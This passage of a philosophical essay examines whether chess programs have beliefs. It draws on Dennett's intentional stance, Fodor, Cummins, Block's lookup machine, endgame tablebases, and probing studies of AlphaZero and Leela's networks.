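| 33% | 297 | 2,915 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

We also need a few bits to state the bar-code rule, which makes the description of the last picture slightly longer than the bit map, as Dennett says it should be. At 25% noise, naming the positions would take more than twice as many bits as the bit map. The best code still saves about 170 bits, so the pattern is there even though an inefficient description of it saves nothing.

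A pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. If we divided the same dots into groups of four and wrote each group as one digit in base 16, the bars would be very hard to see. In Dennett's other example, expert chess players can accurately remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse with the same pieces in random positions. Novices find both equally hard because they haven't learned to see the patterns in the real position.

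We can measure a program's moves in the same way. Suppose it has 30 legal moves each turn, so that recording its choice takes log₂ 30, or about 4.91 bits. A predictor who assumes it wants to win picks out six good moves, and the program plays one of these nine times out of ten. She can record whether the move was among her six, and then which of the six (or of the other 24) it was:

0.47 + 0.9 log₂ 6 + 0.1 log₂ 24 ≈ 3.25 bits

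This saves about 1.65 bits per move, or 66 bits over 40 moves. Explaining how to find good moves will take far more than 66 bits, so there is a net saving only over many games. A program that moves at random plays one of her six moves a fifth of the time, so the same calculation gives 4.91 bits per move again, and nothing is saved however many games it plays.

Dennett's definition of a real pattern is broad. If a program never castles, that counts as a real pattern, because a description that mentions it will be a little shorter than a list of the program's moves. The intentional stance also gives a shorter description, which shows that it captures something real about how the program plays. A further argument is needed to establish that a pattern of this kind amounts to having beliefs.

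### Chess in the Game of Life

The Martian's knowledge of physics is so far beyond ours that it is hard to judge what he would miss. Dennett therefore describes a world in which we know all the physics ourselves, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick of the clock, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off. Nothing else affects what happens, so anyone who applies the rule carefully can predict the future of the grid without error.

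A row of three cells turns into a column, then back into a row, and so on for ever. A "glider" is a shape of five cells that reappears after four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. People who know about gliders and eaters can predict large arrangements without checking each cell, although stray debris sometimes makes their predictions wrong. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, since the cells only go on and off. Dennett asks whether we should say that gliders really move or only that there are moving patterns, and in the second case, whether the patterns are real.

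One could in principle build a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program, out of parts like these. An arrangement of cells could therefore play chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the machine would look like a hazy galaxy from far enough away to see all of it.

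To find the machine's next move from the rule alone, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could instead work out White's best move and expect the stream for that move to appear. Her prediction would be riskier, because the program might play badly or debris might drift in and break the machine.

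This example rules out one explanation of why talk of beliefs works. When we ascribe beliefs to a person, a sceptic can suspect that the beliefs stand in for undiscovered facts about the brain. The Game of Life has no undiscovered laws or hidden parts. Its rule doesn't refer to rooks or checkmate, yet a person who ignores them will miss the most striking regularity on the screen. The sceptic can still point out that this person needs a key to match glider streams with chess moves. But she can't choose any key she likes, any more than Haugeland could with his arithmetic machine.

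### The identical copy

An ordinary chess engine raises a harder problem than the one on the giant screen, because its owner can cheaply read off its next move from a second copy. If the engine is deterministic, meaning that it always plays the same move when everything about its situation is the same, she will never be wrong. A critic can argue as follows:

1. We need to ascribe beliefs to something only if we can't predict it as well without them.
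2. A second copy predicts a deterministic engine perfectly.
3. So we never need to ascribe beliefs to a deterministic engine.

Dennett says that the physical stance gives the best predictions, followed by the design stance and then the intentional stance. He usually defends using the intentional stance on the grounds that the more exact methods tend to require too much computation. This defence doesn't help here, because running the copy takes no more computation than running the engine, so this owner has another feasible way to predict the engine's moves.

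The first premise is the weak one because it assumes we could need beliefs only to predict the next move. If people are deterministic, we could predict everything a stockbroker did from an exact duplicate of him in exactly similar surroundings. We would hardly conclude that he had no beliefs about General Motors, and the duplicate would have them too. A copy repeats a pattern without describing it, just as a second print of the bar-code picture would match the first dot for dot and contain the same five squares.

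Each run of the copy also gives the engine's move in only one position. It shows that the engine won't take the knight on d2, but the owner has to run it again to find out what would happen if Black's h-pawn were one square further forward. After a thousand runs, she still has no account of what the moves have in common. Her copy is also no use against a different engine. A program with a handwritten formula and one with a trained network may have almost no code in common, but both will decline the knight if they look far enough ahead. An opponent who thinks that both programs want to win and can see the checkmate can explain both decisions in the same way.

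Bennett considers the same problem about animals. Chemical explanations go deeper than explanations in terms of beliefs and can be more precise, so why shouldn't we always prefer them? One could answer that some movements have no chemical explanation, but he says nobody believes this now. One could also answer that we often don't know the chemistry, or that we may look at the animal however we like without justification. Bennett thinks Dennett sometimes relies on our ignorance and often sounds as if he thought no justification was necessary. Dennett would do better to rely on the unity condition, since beliefs bring together episodes that chemistry leaves separate. This is the reason that survives the copy objection, because the owner already knows everything that would improve her next prediction but still can't say what the engine's refusals have in common.

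A plain thermostat fails that condition, as the lectern did. It only closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below 65 degrees, so there are no different cases for a belief that the room is cold to bring together. Bennett suggests that this is why so many people feel it is just wrong to say that thermostats have beliefs. The thermostat does pass McCarthy's test for legitimate ascription. Bennett says that his own condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts, so the thermostat does not fail it for being a machine.

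The condition also helps us decide which beliefs and desires to ascribe. If a monkey gives a warning cry, does it want its companions to think that there is a leopard nearby, or only want them to climb a tree? According to Bennett, we need to look at cases where the others could use the information in some other way. If the monkey cries out in those cases too, the leopard rather than the climbing unites its behaviour. We can ask in the same way whether a program wants checkmate or only wants to win pieces. If it regularly gives up its queen to force mate, in positions that otherwise have little in common, only the first desire unites those moves.

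### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, the computer scientists Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to replace these judgements with a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a thing. Describing it as a device means directly specifying its output for each input. Describing it as an agent means specifying its goal and predicting that it will do whatever best achieves that goal. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that the thing is an agent, and illustrate the method with an object moving around a small grid.

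The numbers from the earlier chess example show how such a comparison works. Suppose the device description says only that all 30 legal moves are equally likely. The agent description gives each of the six good moves a probability of 0.15 and each of the others about 0.004. Every time the program plays a good move, the odds that it is an agent go up by a factor of 4.5, and every time it doesn't, they fall to an eighth of what they were. After nine good moves and one bad one, the change is

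4.5⁹ × 0.125 ≈ 95,000

Even someone who first put the odds at a thousand to one against its being an agent should now put them at about 95 to one in favour.

This result is so decisive because the device description was so poor. The engine's full listing predicts every move with certainty, so given enough moves it will do better than the predictor's six candidates. One common way to penalize complexity is to halve a description's initial probability for every extra bit. If the listing is a million bits longer than an account of how to find good moves, it will overtake that account after roughly 300,000 moves. We would then have to decide whether the listing describes an agent or a device. The machine running it searches for the move with the highest score, which sounds like an agent trying to achieve something, but the listing also fixes an output for every input, as a device description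 does. The calculation gives an exact answer only after we have decided which descriptions belong on which side and how heavily to penalize length.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a different test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose stalemate counted as a win instead of a draw. A machine that replays moves from a stored list would go on as before, but a searching program that received the new rule would start aiming for stalemate. The copy objection does not apply to this test, since a copy of the searching program would adapt in the same way.

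Philosophers have also used the value of belief-based explanations to argue that AI systems are agents. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks Dennett goes wrong by making agency consist in our ability to interpret something as an agent. His alternative is to treat that ability as evidence. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having the licence isn't what being able to drive consists in. Likewise, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that there really is gravity. The argument can be set out like this:

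1. If our best explanations of something have to mention certain states, we have good evidence that it has them.
2. Our best explanations of some AI systems have to mention beliefs and goals.
3. So we have good evidence that those systems have beliefs and goals.

List defends something like the second premise by looking for what makes a difference to an action. If someone raises her arm to vote, her intention explains this better than the exact state of her brain does. Without the intention she wouldn't have raised her arm, and with it she would have done so even if a few neurons had been in a different state. We can say something similar about the program that leaves the knight alone. Many of the numbers in its memory could have been different without changing its decision, but if it had found no checkmate, it would have taken the knight.

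This shows that a bit-by-bit description of the program's memory is the wrong level for explaining the move, but not that the right level has to mention beliefs. An engineer could say that the search gave the capture a very low score, which identifies the same difference without calling it a belief. The argument needs a case where explanations like the engineer's also fail. The best candidates are generalizations that hold across engines with different designs, because one engine's scores and searches may have no exact counterpart in another.

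List then argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. He reports that Martela (2025) uses the same conditions to argue that agents built on large language models already have a functional kind of free will. List leaves open whether any current system meets these conditions. He considers the objection that a language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which would be evidence against it having stable beliefs. This objection is weaker for a chess engine, whose play shows a settled goal.

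### The thermostat that is hard to reinterpret

Even if a machine's behaviour has the right sort of pattern, we may be free to choose what its states are about. Dennett illustrates this with the thermostat. It is too generous to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold or the boiler is on, because it has no concept of a room or a boiler. We can say only that it believes that some A is too F, and that it should do K if it wants A to be less F. If we connected the same mechanism to different equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

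Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He teaches it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler's fuel, buy that fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the machine more complicated inside and gives its states a larger role as conclusions and as premises for further reasoning. Each also makes the machine harder to use for anything except keeping a room warm. In the end hardly any interpretation fits except the obvious one, and Dennett says we can then credit the machine with beliefs about heat and about this very room.

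The constraint works in both directions. If we keep the machine's state fixed, only a very particular environment will suit it. If we move it to a new environment and let its state change, it will detect the difference and adjust. The plain thermostat, by contrast, would keep closing its switch without detecting that it now controlled a train.

These additions also help the thermostat pass Bennett's test. Shivering people, a spoken complaint and the date in Winnipeg have little in common as inputs, and buying fuel is not much like checking for draughts. But each input indicates that the room is cold, or likely to be, and each action is something the machine can do about it.

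Unlike the plain thermostat, a chess engine has an enormous amount going on inside, but it has very few connections to the world. If it sends and receives moves only as text, its internal organization rules out interpreting its states as being about the speed of a train, but not as being about another game with the same form, as with Haugeland's peg solitaire and dominoes. A camera and an arm would narrow the possible interpretations, and so would the ability to recognize many designs of chess set, notice when someone knocks over a piece, and understand an opponent who says "check". Most engines have none of these, so on this test we remain fairly free to reinterpret what their states are about.

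Not even people pass the test completely. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid people there call water has a different chemical composition. If someone instantly swapped you with your double, neither of you would notice. Dennett concludes that we differ from the thermostat only in degree, though the difference is very large, since the thermostat's twin world could be a water tank while yours would have to be an almost perfect replica of this one. Which boiler a belief is about also depends on where the believer is. The thermostat's belief is about a certain boiler because someone has attached the thermostat to it, and yours is about the one in your cellar.

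Strange cases can still make it unclear what a belief is about. In a story of Dennett's, Tom carves his initials on the washroom wall of a pizza parlour. His friends drug him and take him to another branch, where he wakes up. Is his belief that he carved his initials on the washroom wall true and about the first branch, or false and about the second? McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, compares the word "about" to an electronic component that the manufacturer guarantees only under certain conditions. Tom's case falls outside the conditions the word is meant for. We could extend its use to cover him, but we shouldn't assume that there is already an answer. Likewise, there may be no answer yet to whether the states of an engine that gets its moves as text are about the wooden rook or the rook on the screen.

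### Oneself and one's opponent

Dennett points out a flaw in his own story of the Martian. The Martian is competing with a human, so he must think that she has made a prediction and wants to win. If he can see this in her, he should be able to see it in Mrs Gardner too. Dennett suggests that the human might have learned the Martian language and disguised herself as a Martian, but that only changes whom the Martian takes to be a believer. Creatures who observe, form theories and communicate already think of themselves in terms of beliefs and goals, so the Martians can't lack those concepts.

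People can take the physical stance toward themselves, for example when they look at an X-ray of their own broken arm, but according to Dennett they can't take only that stance. A woman who calculates from physics that she will move her bishop still has to decide whether she trusts the calculation, and in doing so she treats herself as someone with evidence and beliefs. She needs the same attitude toward anyone she hopes to learn from.

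Deciding what to do also requires the intentional stance. McCarthy imagines a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. It starts to compare the two possible orders, then remembers that it is a deterministic device and concludes that it makes no sense to say it can do either, since it will do whichever it is fated to do. A robot that reasoned like this would never work out that it should paint the ceiling first to keep its feet clean. It has to treat both orders as possible, even though its program determines which one it will choose. A chess player also has to treat different moves as possible, because she can't find a good one by waiting to see what her brain will do.

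None of this shows that a chess engine has beliefs. The player can't stop treating herself as a reasoner, but she can treat the engine's score like a reading on a gauge, because the engine doesn't offer her reasons or answer her questions. The engine compares its own moves before it chooses, and minimax assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. But we could say that the engine takes the intentional stance toward itself and its opponent only if we already thought it had beliefs, so its search can't be our evidence that it does.

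Dennett's essay "Mechanism and Responsibility" is about what would happen if we gave up the intentional stance toward people. It starts from the worry, quoted in *Tropism and Equivocation*, that a complete mechanical explanation of somebody's movements would make any explanation in terms of purposes "otiose", or pointless. Blaming people or reasoning with them would then seem equally pointless. *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered* describes his answer as an attempt to reconcile the two kinds of explanation by making the intentional kind more systematic. The stockbroker example shows how they can coexist. A physical account of his finger movements doesn't compete with the fact that he wanted the shares, because only his wanting them connects this telephone call with the others he would have made instead.

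If blaming someone means treating her as a person who had reasons and could have responded to better ones, then blame requires the intentional stance, though we can take the stance without blaming anyone. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett says some computers "undeniably" are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts. An opponent who says the program wants her queen therefore isn't committed to treating it fairly. In "Conditions of Personhood", Dennett discusses two further themes he finds in many writers. One is that treating something as a person is part of what makes it one, and the other is that a person must be able to reciprocate in some way.

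Dennett later applied these ideas to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* he calls Deep Blue the best candidate for Kasparov's responsible opponent, but says that this is not enough for full moral responsibility. A grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame him if he didn't. Deep Blue could take account of a threat to its king, but it could not weigh a promise against winning.

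## Whether the ascribed beliefs must be found inside the machine

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program complaining about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The designer added that an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett remarked that the comment helped people predict the rival program's play, although nothing in that program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

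If the comment that the rival program thinks it should get its queen out early is literally true, a machine can believe something without storing it anywhere. If beliefs have to be stored, the comment is only a handy way to describe a fault. We can't tell which is right by watching the rival play, because its queen comes out early either way.

### Why Dennett doesn't look for stored beliefs

Dennett imagined two robots that act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like. Sally gives the same responses as Ruth but works them out by another method, so her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Stich explains that the three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance, because Mary's beliefs predict each one's actions equally well.

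Dennett thought that two people who both believe snow is white might be no more alike inside than Mary and Sally. He saw no more reason to expect them to have the same program than the same brain chemistry. If believing something required one particular program state, psychologists might discover that people don't have beliefs at all. Dennett wanted to rule this out, partly because he thought that people without beliefs and desires couldn't act responsibly.

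This is a good reason to reject a theory that ties each belief to a single state of a single program. It is a weaker objection to the more modest view that every believer must store the content of the belief in some form, which may vary from one believer to another. Fodor held a view of this kind.

### Beliefs as stored representations

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, recalls Quine's view that we can't manage without talk of beliefs in daily life but can't make real science out of it. Fodor expected science to vindicate such talk. In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, he claims that whenever someone believes something, she has an internal representation with that content, which helps to cause what she does. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, describes Fodor's picture of a "belief box" and a "desire box". The same representation can be in either box, and its effects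 depend on which box it is in. A chess player with "Black's queen is off the board" in her belief box will stop worrying about the queen, but if it is in her desire box, she will try to capture the queen.

Shannon's program contains some obvious candidates for Fodor's representations. When the number for e1 is 4, the move generator lists rook moves from that square, and the evaluation function adds five points for White. The number therefore represents a white rook on e1, at least under the usual interpretation, and it affects the program's moves in a way that fits that content. The program has nothing comparable for "I should get my queen out early".

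Fodor replied by asking whether the machine in Dennett's example consults a rule about the queen as a step in its operations. He assumed it doesn't, so the thought about the queen never occurs to the machine and never causes a move. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". In his view, a machine must explicitly represent the positions it calculates with but need not represent the rules by which it calculates.

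Fodor also allowed people to go on ascribing beliefs that nobody has stored, as long as they don't use them to explain behaviour. Chandler reports that he compared this to water. People used to call many different liquids water, but the H2O in them quenched thirst. Fodor thought that explanations that mention beliefs similarly depend on stored representations, and that the other cases are beliefs in name only.

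This is a reasonable way to draw the line, but the designer's comment does seem to explain why the rival program lost its queen in game after game. Fodor could reply that "it tends to bring its queen out early" explains those losses just as well, without mentioning thoughts. We can test whether the comment adds anything by setting the program to lose. A player who believed that bringing her queen out early helps her to win would now keep it at home. If the program still brought its queen out early, it would only have a habit, but if it kept the queen at home, its behaviour would be changing with its goal, as we expect of something with a belief.

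Suppose a chess program's evaluation function gives a bonus for an active queen. If the owner makes the program lose by having it prefer low scores, it will keep its queen at home. A program with an instruction to move the queen early whatever the score would still move it early. So a program can pass a test that a mere habit would fail, even if it stores no sentence about the queen.

### How a program can have information it doesn't store

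Dennett distinguished three ways in which a machine can represent something. By his definition, which Chandler quotes, information is explicit if the right place in the machine contains an item with that meaning and the machine has a mechanism that can read it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. If Shannon's 64 numbers include three white knights and two black ones, White's extra knight is implicit until the evaluation function counts it. Tacit information helps to explain what the machine does, although it is neither stored nor implied by anything stored. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic tacitly, without reading a stored statement of them.

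Fodor thought that implicit information couldn't explain behaviour until someone worked it out. Chess supports this view. A forced checkmate may follow from the position and the rules, but it can't explain a program's move if the program never finds it. The belief about the queen is a harder case because it seems to be tacit, and "tacit" could cover several arrangements.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, tries to separate them. He first points out that reading the program isn't enough, because a machine can construct new representations while it runs. A program might contain a rule that, in a certain kind of situation, sets the goal of moving its most valuable piece. If that situation usually arises early, the machine will set the goal of moving its queen, although the rule doesn't mention queens. Cummins calls this case boring because the machine then represents the goal explicitly.

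The information a machine has can also depend on the order in which it does things. Cummins imagines a system that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if nothing in its memory records this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its designer thought mainly about later stages of the game, the scores might reward aggressive moves. Few moves are aggressive in the opening, so the program would turn to the queen too soon.

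In other cases the information is partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy" can get a driver to Cummins's house without specifying its location. Similarly, a program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond in a way that leaves only the queen to protect its knights. Cummins says that bringing out the queen is then really the opponent's goal.

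We could tell these last two programs apart by playing each against a weak opponent. The program that considers its pieces in the wrong order would still move its queen early, but the one with poor tactics probably wouldn't, because its opponent wouldn't force the queen out. Against strong opponents, the designer's comment would be equally useful for both programs, so we can't infer from its usefulness there what produces the behaviour.

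Finally, a program might include the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the machine has the belief even in this case. It carries out the instruction, he says, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. A belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning, and there has to be possible evidence for or against it. The program can't reason from the instruction or find out that it is bad advice. It does represent the position on the board, and Cummins thinks those representations play something like the role of beliefs.

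Cummins argues that the operating system or interpreter (the software that runs the program) reads the instruction, and the chess program does not. He is answering the objection that the instruction must be explicit because the computer has to read it before carrying it out. If engineers built the same program directly into a circuit, nothing would read the instruction. This seems right about the program's reasoning, though it requires us to treat one computer as two systems, one of which can represent something the other doesn't.

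Chandler suggests instead that the program has a tacit desire to bring out its queen, because producing an early queen is a function of its behaviour. This doesn't fit the cases Cummins describes, in which the early queen is a side effect that no one wanted. A fault can occur regularly without being what the machine is for. The designer's comment is still informative about such a fault, but the evidence for calling it a belief is weak unless the program uses the information for more than repeating the same mistake.

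### A machine that looks up every reply

Dennett could accept all these distinctions and still say that the inner workings matter only because they affect behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to refute any such view about intelligence.

Suppose a judge types remarks to the machine for an hour and it types back. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. A huge team of programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types something, it finds a conversation that begins with those words and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with everything typed so far, and so on. It can answer anything the judge types, but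 Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. The argument is:

1. If the capacity to behave intelligently were enough for intelligence, anything that could respond sensibly to whatever people said would be intelligent.
2. The lookup machine could respond sensibly to whatever people said.
3. The lookup machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to behave intelligently is not enough for intelligence.

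Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason at all, so a person of ordinary ability has it as much as a genius does. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Block supports by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

Block also gives an example from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and holds his own brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. A spectator who could see only one board could predict Jones's moves quite well by ascribing plans to him, but the plans belong to the grandmaster on the other board. Block reports that the story is said to be true.

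Block accepts that a machine designed by intelligent people need not be like Jones. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he would count its intelligence as its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. He also doesn't require a machine to think as we do, since he would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. He excludes only processing that is far too simple, and admits he can't say exactly how rich the processing needs to be.

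Block's conclusion is about intelligence, so applying it to belief takes another step. Block (1995) notes in *The mind as the software of the brain* that words on a page are about things but have no intelligence, so aboutness doesn't always require intelligence. The lookup machine's sentences could therefore be about something. But Dennett called a predictable system a believer "in the fullest sense", and it is hard to see how something with no thought or reason could be a believer in that sense. If Block is right about the machine, it is also a counterexample to Dennett's claim.

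### Endgame tables

Chess players already use a machine much like Block's for positions with few pieces, called an endgame tablebase. It stores the result of every such position if both sides play perfectly. The Syzygy tablebases, which many engines and chess websites use, cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They contain more than 400 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes.

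A computer makes such a table by working backwards. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side that has been mated. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, it marks the player's position as won. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it marks the position as lost. It repeats these steps until it finds no more wins or losses, then marks every other position as a draw. To choose a move, a program only has to list the legal moves and look up the position after each one. The program will never turn a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss.

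The table correctly lists the fortress with a bishop and an h-pawn as a draw. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, most of which no human player can explain.

The intentional stance works very well for a program that plays from such a table, even though the program only looks up its moves. We can say that it wants to win and knows which moves keep the win, and then predict that it will never turn a won position into a draw or a loss. The program also meets Bennett's unity condition, since it avoids bad captures in positions that otherwise have nothing in common.

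The table is also a problem for Fodor. Each position has an entry marking it as a win, draw or loss, and a mechanism reads the entry to produce a move. If explicit storage and the right effects were enough for belief, the program would have trillions of beliefs about chess endings, far more than any grandmaster. Most people who think Block's machine has no thoughts will say the same about this one. Cummins's conditions explain that judgment better than the presence or absence of a stored item does. The program can't use an entry as a premise for anything except its next move, and nothing that happens in a game could lead it to revise one.

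### Whether the size of the table matters

The obvious reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. He considers a version of this objection himself. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, then the number of possible conversations is

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. A table for the whole of chess would be smaller, but still far too large to build. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10^43 possible positions, more than 10^28 times as many as the Syzygy tables cover. Adding a piece also makes a table more than a hundred times larger. The five-piece Syzygy tables take up about a gigabyte and the six-piece tables about 150 gigabytes.

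Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" meant "able to respond sensibly", an unintelligent machine that responded sensibly would be as impossible as a married bachelor, however large the universe was. He adds that treating the definition as a law of psychology would not avoid the problem, because the limits on how much a machine can store come from physics, and human psychology could be the same in a world where matter could hold more information.

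Dennett made a better objection in a reply to an early version of Block's paper. He suggested adding to the definition of intelligence that the machine must respond sensibly without its search growing exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the new condition is unclear. If the machine only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, a compressed lookup machine might qualify. If it has to avoid such growth altogether, human beings might not qualify, since our methods may also become unmanageable when a problem is large enough.

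In chess, tablebases can cover positions with up to seven pieces before the combinatorial explosion makes them impractical. Minimax search faces the same explosion, since each extra move multiplies the work. Engines still succeed because they can search far enough for practical purposes.

For small endings, however, the lookup machine exists, so we don't have to argue about what is merely possible. Someone who thinks that behaviour is enough for belief must either accept that the tablebase program has beliefs or find a difference between its behaviour and a searching engine's. The second option is more promising. The two play equally well within the table, but if we add an eighth piece, the tablebase program has nothing to look up, while the searching engine plays on. Making stalemate a win would also separate them, as it separates a searching program from a stored list of moves.

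Block could add more tables to cover these cases, but we could then think of others. No lookup machine that could be built would have an answer for everything. Block therefore has a good argument against defining intelligence or belief purely by behaviour, but we can still use behaviour as evidence about what is inside. A program that plays well from any ordinary position must be working out at least some of its moves, because no computer could hold a table of them all.

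### Whether the thinking happened earlier

Another reply is that people supplied the intelligence behind the lookup machine's answers when they made its table. Block agrees about his own machine, since its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because of the person at the other end, though the programmers never hear what the judge says.

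This doesn't fit endgame tables so well. Their programmers couldn't have thought of all the moves in a win that takes 500 moves. The tables come from exhaustive calculation, so they don't repeat any grandmaster's ideas. Block answers in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its lack of intelligence comes from the very simple way it processes information. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone thought of the moves.

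But the reply is a problem for anyone who treats the tablebase program and a searching engine very differently. Working back from checkmate is minimax in reverse order. If an engine that runs minimax expects its opponent to find the best reply, then the computer that made the table seems to have expected the same, and the playing program relies on that computer's results. People constantly rely on stored results too. Someone who knows that seven eights are fifty-six doesn't work it out each time, and may never have worked it out at all, but we still say she believes it.

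So someone who looks up an answer can still believe it. The woman can also use the fact to see that eight sevens are fifty-six or to notice a mistake on a bill. If she could only say "fifty-six" when someone said "seven eights", we would doubt that she understood it. Her case suggests that how a machine connects its answers to one another matters more than whether it stores them.

### Inside trained chess networks

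An engine such as Leela or AlphaZero falls between these cases. Its network can't contain a separate answer for each of 10^43 positions, and nobody wrote rules for it that we could read, so researchers have to find out what it represents.

The network's weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. For each position, the network uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations. Fodor's distinction fits weights and activations fairly well. The weights resemble rules that a machine follows without representing them, and a tendency to bring the queen out early could be spread across millions of weights. If the network has anything like a belief about the present game, we should look for it in the activations.

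In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, which had learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The researchers used a conventional program to calculate facts about each position in a large set, such as the balance of material, the safety of the kings and whether there was a threat of checkmate. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate such a fact from a network's activations, usually by multiplying each activation by a number and adding up the results. They repeated this for each layer of the network and for versions saved at different stages of training.

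The probes could recover many of the concepts, generally better after training than before. The network's relative values for the pieces also came close to the ones people use. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared the play of different versions. He found that the version from 32,000 training steps understood material better than the one from 16,000, and that by 64,000 steps the network had improved at judging king safety.

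Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network considers future moves. They ran the network without its usual search, so it proposed a move after a single pass through its layers. Using puzzles in which the right first move depends on what happens later, they trained a probe to identify, from the network's internal state, the best move two turns ahead, which is the network's own next move after the opponent replies. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela found a single best line.

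The researchers also intervened in Leela's network, which keeps a separate group of activations for each square of the board. They ran it on a slightly altered position, copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position, and recorded how much the preferred move changed. Replacing the activations for the square of a future move often had an unusually large effect, even though a piece might not reach that square for another two turns. This is better evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the network uses something about that square to choose its current move.

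Later work supports the finding but complicates it. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. The depth of this look-ahead depended heavily on the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) read off which move Leela's network would choose at each layer. Its play generally improved from layer to layer, but sometimes it had the solution to a puzzle in a middle layer and dropped it before the end. It is hard to say whether such a network ever believed that the move was best, because it had the answer in a form that would have produced the right move, but then chose a different one.

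In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that people might not have yet. They searched for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if it seemed uncommon in human play. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. This suggests that the patterns correspond to something another player can use, though four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice.

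### What a successful probe shows

A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well it could have done without the network. If only one position in twenty contains a threat of checkmate, a probe that always outputs "no" will be right 95% of the time. Some facts are also easy to read directly from the board, so a probe that counts the pieces correctly may have learned to count them from the network's input, without detecting anything the network computed.

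Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can read. The network may never use it. A doctor can read a patient's age from an X-ray, but that doesn't mean the patient's bones use that information. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the move changes as expected.

Interventions could also help show whether a network has misrepresented a position. In the position with the undefended knight on d2, suppose that White's rook is on a1 and a white piece on b1 blocks it from reaching e8. A probe nevertheless indicates a threat of checkmate, and the network doesn't take the knight. Either the probe is wrong about the network or the network has misrepresented the position. Researchers could adjust the activations until the probe indicates no threat. If the network then takes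 the knight, those activations were probably making it behave as if there were a threat. If it still doesn't, they may have had nothing to do with its decision. The first result would identify a state inside the machine that is false of the position and also explains the mistake.

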